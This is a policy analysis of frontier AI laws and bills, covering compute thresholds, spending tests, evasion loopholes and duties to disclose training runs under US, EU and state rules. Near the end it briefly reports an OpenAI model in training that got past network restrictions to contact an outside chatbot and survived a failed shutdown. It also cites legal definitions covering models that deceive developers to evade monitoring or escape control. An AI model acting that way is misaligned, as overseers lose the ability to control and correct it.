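On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two more bills. AB 1 would strengthen the state's current law, SB 53, and extend it to more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would lower the model threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). AB 1 also has a spending test, which is included in the summary on its sponsor's website, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). SB 27 would slow AI research at the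 biggest developers. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out the bill's tests.

| Law or bill | Status | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Revenue or spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Revoked in 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| EU AI Act (2024) | In force | 10^25 | None |
| California SB 53 (2025) | In force | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
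| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Enacted | 10^26 | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in Congress | 10^26 | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending; "very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion; both measured over 36 months |
| California AB 1 | Introduced December 2026 | 10^25 | Strongest duties above $100 million a year in frontier research spending |
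| California SB 27 | Introduced December 2026 | 10^25 | Above $1 billion in frontier research spending over 12 months |

The 2023 order set a separate compute threshold for biological models, a thousand times lower than the general one. A specialised model can be dangerous in its own field with far less compute than a general-purpose model needs, so the general threshold alone would miss it.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, combined a compute test with a cost test. As Pistillo and colleagues describe, the version that the legislature passed in 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A cost test narrows the law's reach over time, because a run of 10^26 operations is no longer covered once cheaper chips bring its cost below $100 million.

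### How many models and companies each line catches

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. That count is now a year and a half old, and the current number is surely much higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Kumar and Manning also expected each year to add more such models than the year before.

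A regulator's workload depends more on the number of developers than on the number of models. Many of the models come from the same few companies, and spending tests further reduce the number of companies covered. SB 27 is aimed at the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The "very large" tier of the FRONTIER Act would probably cover a similar number. A regulator could read submissions from five or ten companies closely, but would struggle to do so for a hundred.

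The EU's 10^25 threshold applies to companies of any size, so a small company that crosses it is covered in the same way as Google. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to covering small companies in the United States. In October 2026 he warned that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he said that leading models used roughly 10^27, about a hundred times the 10^25 threshold, and that compliance costs would favour the companies best able to pay them, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

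A duty triggered by compute alone could apply to start-ups. If a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, a well-funded start-up can already afford one, and falling chip prices will make such runs affordable for others.

However, a size test largely answers the objection. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering only developers that pass 10^25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, describing the draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. A bill with the framework's size test would cover very few start-ups, even if many of them crossed 10^25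 FLOP.

Start-ups that adapt someone else's model need separate treatment. The FRONTIER Act's compute count includes "the original training run", so a company that lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might seem to have trained a frontier model itself. The Commission's guidelines avoid this by generally treating a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. SB 1047 set fixed minimums for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of $10 million. Either rule would exempt a start-up that fine-tunes a large model with little compute.

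### Better algorithms

Lifland and colleagues, who have advised a co-sponsor of SB 27, have the opposite complaint to Sacks's: they think the exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP is too broad. Under SB 27, a large developer would have to wait a set period before using a new frontier model to speed up its own AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to avoid the wait by using smaller models for that research, because a new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could outperform the older, larger models the bill would let them use.

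These positions are more compatible than they look. Sacks worries that the threshold covers companies that are too small, while Lifland's group worries that it misses models that are too capable to exempt. Combining a lower compute threshold with a higher spending test could partly address both concerns.

The problem with smaller models gets worse as training methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the training compute every nine months would. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take only 10^25 in about two and a half years. The estimate is several years old, and the pace may well be faster now that AI does a growing share of the work on algorithms.

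The models exempted by a fixed threshold become more capable each year, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips also bring more companies above the threshold, which may be a reason to raise it, especially if the models just above it have become common and defences are now adequate for the risks they pose.

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could only raise the compute, revenue and spending figures. It would have to review them at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The bill directs the regulator to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but those advances are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do. The restriction reassures small companies that officials won't extend the duty to more companies, but it makes the threshold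 less useful as a warning of dangerous capabilities.

A relative threshold, such as one covering every run within a factor of ten of the largest so far, would adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning estimated that this rule would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a far steadier number than a fixed threshold would give. But a company would need to know the size of its competitors' largest runs, which they may keep secret, so the regulator would have to publish a figure at regular intervals. The threshold would also rise whenever the leading companies trained something bigger, so a model that was dangerous enough to cover last year could fall below the threshold this year without having become any safer.

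### Distillation, thinking time and split runs

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose the 4 × 10^11-parameter model in the example generates 10^12 tokens of training material, which takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A student with 3 × 10^10 parameters then trains on 10^13 tokens, made up of that material and other text, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Even with the teacher's computation included, the total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the lowest general threshold in the table, yet the student may have acquired much of the teacher's ability.

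This loophole is fairly small if one company makes both models, because the regulator already has a file on the teacher and a student usually remains weaker than its teacher overall. It is more serious when a company distils a competitor's model, since the company doing the distilling may never have filed anything. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to deal with this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Such a rule relies on developers to disclose where their training data came from.

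A training threshold does not count the compute a model uses after training. A developer can let a model work longer on each answer, or run many copies on one problem, and get better results without any more training. The threshold still identifies the models with the most underlying ability, and the developer can forecast in its file how they will perform with the most compute it plans to allow. But no threshold based on training compute alone can correct for the possibility that a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and run for hours on a problem will outperform one trained with 2 × 10^25 that answers immediately.

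Even if the law adds a run's stages together, a developer might stay under the threshold by splitting the run into branches. The developer in the example could make three copies of its pretrained model and give each different post-training, one for programming, one for biology and one for computer use, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP apiece. Each copy would have a total of 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold, although the company would have used 1.56 × 10^26 in all. If software then sent each question to the relevant copy, users would have something close to a single, stronger model. A law could close this gap by adding up the compute of models that a company offers or uses as one system, counting their shared pretraining once.

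A company could also split itself up. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' revenue and spending together, which covers subsidiaries but not independent firms. Lifland and colleagues worry that developers covered by SB 27 could leave some AI research to start-ups, and that the results would still reach the developers. They also point out that the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, so a company with several kinds of chips could arrange its work to lower the reported figure. Under a disclosure duty, the regulator could limit this by prescribing one counting method and requiring developers to keep the supporting records.

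### Triggers based on the company

Many of these evasions depend on making an individual model look small. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead, with a trigger such as its total annual spending on AI research and development. Companies already track their spending, and a developer could not escape the duty by training a smaller model.

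A revenue test could miss a new company that has billions from investors but no product, even if it trains one of the world's largest models. The company would avoid SB 53's heavier duties and the "large" tier of the FRONTIER Act, because that tier requires revenue as well as spending. The spending tests in AB 1 and SB 27 could still cover it.

The table below applies five possible triggers to four invented runs. The established developer earns $10 billion a year and spends $8 billion on AI research. The newcomer has no revenue and spends $2 billion. The start-up earns $20 million and spends $60 million.

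| Trigger | Established developer, 10^27 FLOP | Established developer, 8 × 10^24 FLOP | Newcomer, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Start-up, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Over 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | No | No |
| Over 10^25 FLOP and over $1 billion in research spending | Yes | No | Yes | No |
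| Over $1 billion in research spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the spending test, used alone, covers the established developer's smaller model. But it would also cover every other run at that company, including thousands of small experiments that nobody needs to hear about. A company test can determine who has to report, but not which runs they report. A low compute threshold could do that, and it would put no burden on start-ups because it would apply only within the covered companies.

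The start-up's run falls outside most of the triggers, as Sacks wants. But this also means a small company with an unusually efficient method or a specialised biological model could build something dangerous without having to tell anyone.

### Triggers based on capability

A capability trigger would apply the duty to models that can do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, however little compute went into them. Anthropic suggests such a threshold may eventually make sense, because dangerous models may take less and less compute to train.

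Before training, the developer would have to rely on its own forecast of the model's capabilities, and a low forecast would excuse it from submitting evidence that might show the forecast was wrong. A law could avoid some of this circularity by requiring a file for a company's next substantial training run once any of its existing models had passed a specified test. The developer would still have a reason to test half-heartedly, so someone else would need to run or check the test. A company training its first large model would have no earlier model to test.

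Capability therefore works better as an addition to compute than as a replacement for it. The EU AI Act already partly combines them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the provider can argue otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users. A similar power would let a regulator ask for a disclosure from a start-up with an unusually efficient method, but only if the regulator knew about the start-up.

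## Has any law required disclosure before training?

The United States and the European Union have both required companies to tell the government about very large training runs before starting them. The American requirement, which ended in January 2025, covered a company's plans, security and tests of earlier models. The European requirement is still in force, but a company can meet it with little more than an estimate of compute. Neither has required a leading developer to forecast what its next model could do. Most of the duties in newer California, New York and Illinois laws apply when a company uses a model internally, releases it or has an accident.

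### The American reporting duty

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) told the Commerce Department to require information from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The term meant broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Because the order covered intent, the duty could apply to a company that had not yet trained anything.

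Companies had to report their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they secured them, and how any model they had already developed had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

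The department's Bureau of Industry and Security began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. This is probably the clearest case so far of a government compelling developers to describe training they had not begun. The bureau treated the answers as confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies revealed about their plans.

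In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the reports regular, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have had to notify the bureau by email of any training run of more than 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, giving the company 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete any incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

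Suppose a company decided in March to start a run on 1 September. It would report the plan on 15 April. If the bureau sent its questions on 1 May, the company's answers would be due by 31 May, three months before training. But the rule set no deadline for the bureau's questions, and the company could start training without waiting for them. If the company had instead planned in March to start on 1 May, training would have begun before its first answers were due.

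Under the quarterly schedule, a company could also start a run before it had to report it. If it decided on 20 April to begin on 15 May, its next notice would be due on 15 July, nine days after a 52-day run would have finished. Few companies could arrange a pretraining run within 25 days. Post-training, which the rule's definition of training included, is easier to change at short notice. However, the rule seems to have applied the threshold to each run rather than to the model's total, so a company could have added a large round of post-training without reporting it, as long as that round alone stayed below the threshold.

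### What the bureau could ask

The bureau's questions had to cover the topics listed in the order. These included test results, but only for existing models. The bureau was particularly interested in whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software flaws, used tools to influence real or virtual events, or could copy itself. A company about to start a new training run would report results from its earlier models, and the rule did not require it to use them to forecast the new model's capabilities.

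The bureau could still have asked for a forecast. Its questions had to address the listed topics but "may not be limited to" them, and one of those topics was any other information about the safety and reliability of dual-use models. So the bureau could have come close to requiring full disclosure before training by adding a question to its reporting rule. It is impossible to know whether it would have done so. The reasons it gave for the rule were mostly about national defence, such as whether the military's suppliers could rely on these models and whether adversaries could misuse them.

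The bureau expected the burden to be small. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year answering. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. The estimate supports Belfield's view that reporting costs little compared with a frontier run, but it leaves out the work of preparing a careful capability forecast.

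Some commenters wanted the bureau to ask for more. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended broader quarterly reports to give a more valid picture of companies' red-team results and safety practices. It also proposed a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips to track large clusters. Both would help with the main weakness of self-reporting, which is that the regulator relies on companies to disclose their own planned runs. The rule's own reports on clusters would have helped too, since the bureau could have questioned a company that reported a very large new cluster but no training plans.

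The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. The rule was still a proposal in November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump rescinded the underlying order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The quarterly reports never began, so the survey is the only part of the scheme known to have obtained answers from companies.

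### Notice under the EU AI Act

The EU put its notification requirement into legislation, which is harder to undo than an executive order. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the company knows that it will.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the duty can arise before training. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, notes only that companies can know whether a model will cross the threshold before training is complete. The European Commission goes further in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It reasons that companies plan their runs and allocate compute before pretraining, so they should notify the Commission within the same two weeks if their estimate at that stage is above the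 threshold. The law firm Steptoe reads the guidelines the same way.

On this interpretation, a company can be required to notify the Commission before training starts, depending on when it makes its estimate. If it finishes the estimate on 1 February for a run starting on 1 March, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, by 15 February. If it finishes on 25 February, the deadline is 11 March, ten days into the run. The words "without delay" should usually require earlier notice, and a frontier developer could hardly claim that it settled the size of its run only four days before starting.

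A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute. If it later decides to add enough post-training to pass 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start when it knows the total will cross the threshold. The Commission could therefore get notice before a large round of post-training, which might not have happened under the American reporting schedule.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A company that trained a model purely to speed up its own AI research could also argue that it owed no notice, which is a potentially large gap. The Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission expected notice from companies training or planning models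 "with a view to placing" them on the market.

### What an EU notice contains

In the notice, the company gives its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how it arrived at the number. Under the guidelines, it does not have to give the start date, the location of the cluster, the planned safeguards or the expected capabilities. The company therefore notifies officials without disclosing capabilities, and they learn considerably less than they would have under the American rule.

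The one exception is when a company argues that its model should be exempt from the duties for models with "systemic risk" (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models) because the model won't match the most capable ones available. The company should then include what it knows about the model's expected capabilities. The Commission suggests forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, and strongly advises adding the number of parameters, the training techniques, how the company selected its data and which tools it expects the model to use.

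That is quite close to the specimen submission above, but only companies claiming to be behind the frontier have a reason to write one. A leading developer can accept the classification and send its compute estimate. Regulators therefore get the most evidence about models claimed to be behind the frontier, which are probably the least important.

It is still a useful precedent, because the Commission has already accepted that forecasts from scaling analyses can inform a legal decision about an unfinished model. It has also dealt with two problems that any disclosure duty would face, by requiring the company to supply the evidence and by keeping the company's duties in force while the Commission considers that evidence. If the Commission accepts the company's argument, the company must notify the Commission again when it learns that the facts have changed substantially or that the original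 information was seriously incomplete or misleading.

### What the EU receives after training starts

The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission takes to begin with the large pretraining run. The Commission's guidelines suggest continuous work, with more thorough checks before key decisions. But the Act does not require companies to send the results to the Commission as training proceeds.

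The main documents are required only for models that have reached the market, so they don't help an official who wants to ask about a training run that has yet to start. A company must prepare technical documentation for each of these models, keep it up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company must also publish a summary of the material it used for training.

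A voluntary code of practice gives much of the detail on how companies can comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation group METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety chapter. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a company gives the AI Office a report on a model's risks, evaluations and safeguards by the time it places the model on the EU market.

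The code also requires companies to give evaluators adequate time before release, and recommends at least 20 business days. The evaluators must normally include independent outsiders, though a company can skip this for a model it considers similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. This testing comes too late to inform the decision to start a training run.

Two parts of the code make companies look ahead. When a company decides which attackers its security must withstand, it has to consider the expected capabilities of its models as well as their current ones. In its safety framework, it also estimates when it will build a model in a higher risk tier than any it already has. That estimate describes the company's general progress and gives no evidence about a particular training run, but a company that can make it has already done some of the work needed for disclosure before training.

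### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 91 lets it request information, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets it request measures that range from reducing a risk to taking a model off the market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before their release.

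According to the guidelines, some companies can expect requests for information and access "throughout the entire model lifecycle". The Commission could therefore ask a company for its capability forecast and the tests behind it once pretraining has begun. It has a weaker basis for asking before the run because, by its own account, the lifecycle has not started. It could still ask informally as soon as a notice arrived, since the AI Office says it encourages close cooperation with companies during training. An early notice followed by a request for information is the closest current law comes to disclosure before training, but it depends on officials choosing to ask.

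So far, the AI Office's formal requests for information have covered subjects other than disclosure before training. The office sent the first ones on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from TIC's en la Web, says that they went to more than thirty companies and that the copyright questions were aimed especially at those that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a training-data summary.

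The Commission soon became more forceful in public. On 11 September, a spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, linked the requests to those two companies with the summer's incidents. The office had decided that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

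That decision is some evidence that the law should specify what a company must hand over. Both companies had good reason to appear cooperative after widely reported break-ins, yet the regulator wanted more than the documents they chose to provide. The problem would probably be worse before training, when no incident has drawn attention to the gaps.

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible reason for doubt is that the Act excludes models in research and development, and at least one of the models involved in OpenAI's breach was unreleased. If a court accepted that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model being tested, the Commission would find it even harder to demand evidence about a model that exists only as a plan.

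### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share a design that began with California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted the third, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two but adds a mandatory annual audit by an independent third party.

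In California and Illinois, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training its first model above the compute threshold. From then on, it must report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. If its revenue is high enough, it must also publish a safety framework, though Illinois will require this only from 2028. Starting another training run adds no new duties, because the company is already a frontier developer and its existing framework covers the new model.

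| Event | What the company publishes | What it sends to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Nothing about the run | Illinois: a statement of ownership and contacts, if it doesn't already have one on file |
| Internal use | Nothing about the particular model | California and Illinois: a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Release | A report on the model, including summaries of risk assessments if the developer is large | No separate report on the model |
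| Critical safety incident | Nothing required | A report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Annual audit (Illinois, from 2028) | A summary of the findings and a redacted report | A copy of the redacted report |

The framework has to explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten topics for the framework. None is about the decision to start training, though one is how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

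A company could voluntarily add that decision to its framework, and Kodama and Chen point out that under SB 53, the commitments in a developer's framework are binding. If a company promised to forecast a model's capabilities and test its automatic shutdown before each large run, California could penalise it for failing to do so. But the company decides what to promise, and it can later change those promises. Illinois, for example, lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

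Under these laws, internal use is the earliest stage at which officials regularly receive evidence about what a model might do. A large developer sends its summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the Illinois law sets up similar reporting to the state's emergency management agency. These summaries may describe a model the public has never heard of. They can still come late. A company that starts using a new model the day after sending a summary may not send the next one for three months, and it can propose a different schedule.

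The Illinois law requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators before or when it releases a model, so officials learn about the model at the same time as the public. Giving the model to outsiders for research or evaluation does not count as release, so a company can have it tested for months before it has to publish the summaries.

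### A filing that looks like pre-training disclosure

From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The word "develop" should make the duty apply during training, and perhaps before it. But the statement has to identify only the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. It includes nothing about models, and the company renews it each year or when the information changes, not for each new training run.

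The statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency", so the emergency management agency might try to add questions about planned training runs and expected capabilities. A developer would surely object that lawmakers listed the contents themselves and intended a register of companies. That seems the more natural reading. But Illinois could settle the matter with a short amendment, and it would already have a form, a fee and an office to receive the answers.

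The duty would still apply only to activity at least partly in Illinois. If a company trained a model in another state, it might not need the statement until it deployed the model or began running it in Illinois.

### Accidents during training

A serious accident during a training run may not reach officials, because the states define critical safety incidents narrowly. Under the Illinois law, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

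OpenAI's incident of 20 September, when a model in training contacted an outside chatbot, might not meet that definition, because no injuries were reported and getting past the network restrictions did not necessarily involve deceiving the company. However, the failed shutdown alone would have called for an update to the specimen submission. The EU code is somewhat broader, covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, and giving companies five days to report them whether or not anyone is injured.

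### Who would see what, and when

Suppose a large developer decided on 15 December 2026 to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March 2027, for a model it intended to sell in America and Europe. Under the Commission's interpretation of the Act, it would have to send the Commission its compute estimate by 29 December. If it did some of the work in Illinois, that state would have a list of its owners. No law in the table would by itself require the company to submit evidence about the new model's expected capabilities by 1 March, unless it chose to contest its EU classification.

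| Law | Before the run | After training starts, before release | At release | Capability evidence before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Order 14110 and proposed rule (order revoked January 2025; rule never took effect) | Plans for the next six months, security measures and red-team results for existing models | Quarterly updates | No separate duty | For earlier models only, unless officials asked for more |
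| EU AI Act and code of practice | Compute estimate, within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | Risk assessment by the company; incident reports; answers to the Commission's requests | Technical documentation, available on request; public summary of training data; safety report under the code | Only if the company contests its classification |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Nothing about the run | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Public report on the model | No |
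| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No capability forecast | Incident reports within 72 hours | Public report on the model | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (ownership statement from 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Ownership and contacts | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of risk from internal use | Public report on the model | No |

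## How far do the 2026 federal order and the pending bills go?

American politicians produced a series of measures on frontier AI in 2026, the later ones partly in response to the summer's incidents. Neither the new federal order nor the main bills would routinely require a company to send a regulator a capability forecast before training. The FRONTIER Act comes close, because it would forbid a large developer to train a frontier model without a statement on file, but that statement would contain nothing about the model.

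### The June executive order

The Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. It provides for a classified test of models' cyber capability and for designating some models as covered. A company can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, the selected outside users who get it first.

The details are in a separate framework. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finalised the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day, but did not describe its contents. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed things outsiders did not know, including which models it covers, who has access to the framework, and whether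 it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased American models.

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A voluntary review can work like a licence if no company dares to release a covered model without it. A developer that skipped the review would risk losing officials' goodwill, and would look reckless if the model later caused harm. But a voluntary framework gives officials no formal power to block a release, which a licensing authority would have. As long as the text is secret, it is hard to judge how much pressure companies are under.

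Even if the label is right, this would be licensing of a model's release, because the reviewers need a model to test. Suppose the company in the specimen submission finished post-training on 31 August 2027, spent six weeks on final tests and gave the model to trusted partners on 12 October. Government testers would get access on 12 September at the earliest, more than six months after training began.

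The administration could start the scheme earlier by inviting companies to forecast, before training, how a new model will score on the classified test. Because the test is secret, its questions are unlikely to leak into the training data and inflate the score. A developer would need scores for its previous model and small training runs to forecast well, so government testers would have to test those too and share the results. Forecasting would still be voluntary, and a later president could withdraw the invitation, as Trump withdrew Biden's order.

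### A statement before development

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill is a stand-alone version of part of the broader Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would receive companies' reports and write the detailed rules.

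Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the company's names, its American offices, its main owners and three contacts. A private company must list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years.

The statement in the federal bill closely resembles the Illinois one, but the Illinois agency can at least argue that the law lets it ask for more information. The federal bill lets the Under Secretary prescribe only the "form and manner" of the statement, so it would be difficult to add questions about planned training runs by regulation.

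The timing also weakens the duty, which could take effect well after a company starts training its first frontier model. The duty would begin a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, and a company qualifies only once it has started training a frontier model. If a well-funded newcomer qualified on 1 March, the day its first frontier run began, it could file as late as 30 May. On the specimen's schedule, pretraining would end 11 days later.

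Still, Congress could turn this statement into disclosure before training by requiring it to include the size, expected capabilities, supporting tests and safeguards for each frontier training run the company plans. The bill already requires a company to renew its statement by the date of any material change to the information in it, so a material change to a training plan would require a new filing. Because the company needs a current statement to develop a model, it could not lawfully start the run until it had filed. It would not need approval, since the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a statement.

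The amendment would also have to count planned compute and remove the 90-day grace period for a newcomer's first run. It should set a lead time, perhaps 30 days, because a company could otherwise file on the morning the run starts. It would also need to protect the new contents from public release, because the bill exempts only auditors' reports and related material from freedom-of-information requests.

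### What the Under Secretary could do without an amendment

The bill offers a less direct route by requiring each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework would have to cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it internally, but the bill does not mention the decision to train.

However, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and those rules must address at least the listed topics. A rule could therefore require every framework to include a capability forecast and a shutdown test before each large run. The company would have to prepare the forecast but would not have to send it to anyone.

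For the largest developers, a licensed auditor could read the evidence, because the bill gives auditors access to the records they reasonably need. The Under Secretary could then request the auditor's supporting materials. The evidence might reach the government this way, but only if the auditor examined the relevant run at the right time. A company could also challenge the rule in court. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", and the company's lawyers would likely cite that description.

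### Reports at release and during internal use

The bill's regular reports come later in a model's life. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, including the results. Staff in Rep. Trahan's office say the report also covers capabilities, but the bill doesn't list them separately, so readers would have to learn about them from the risk assessments. If the first deployment is confidential for security reasons, the developer can delay publication but must send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the deployment begins.

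Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, much as in California. Because the summaries concern internal use, they could describe an unreleased model that staff already use but need not mention one the company has yet to build.

Officials would be more likely to learn of accidents during training than they are under current state laws. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and loss of control or theft of model weights would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's September incident would fit this definition more easily than the one in Illinois law, though the company might dispute whether a half-trained model is a "frontier model".

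The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time to monitor significant changes in risk. A huge new training run could reasonably count as such a change, but the Under Secretary would have to know about it first.

### Power to stop training

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

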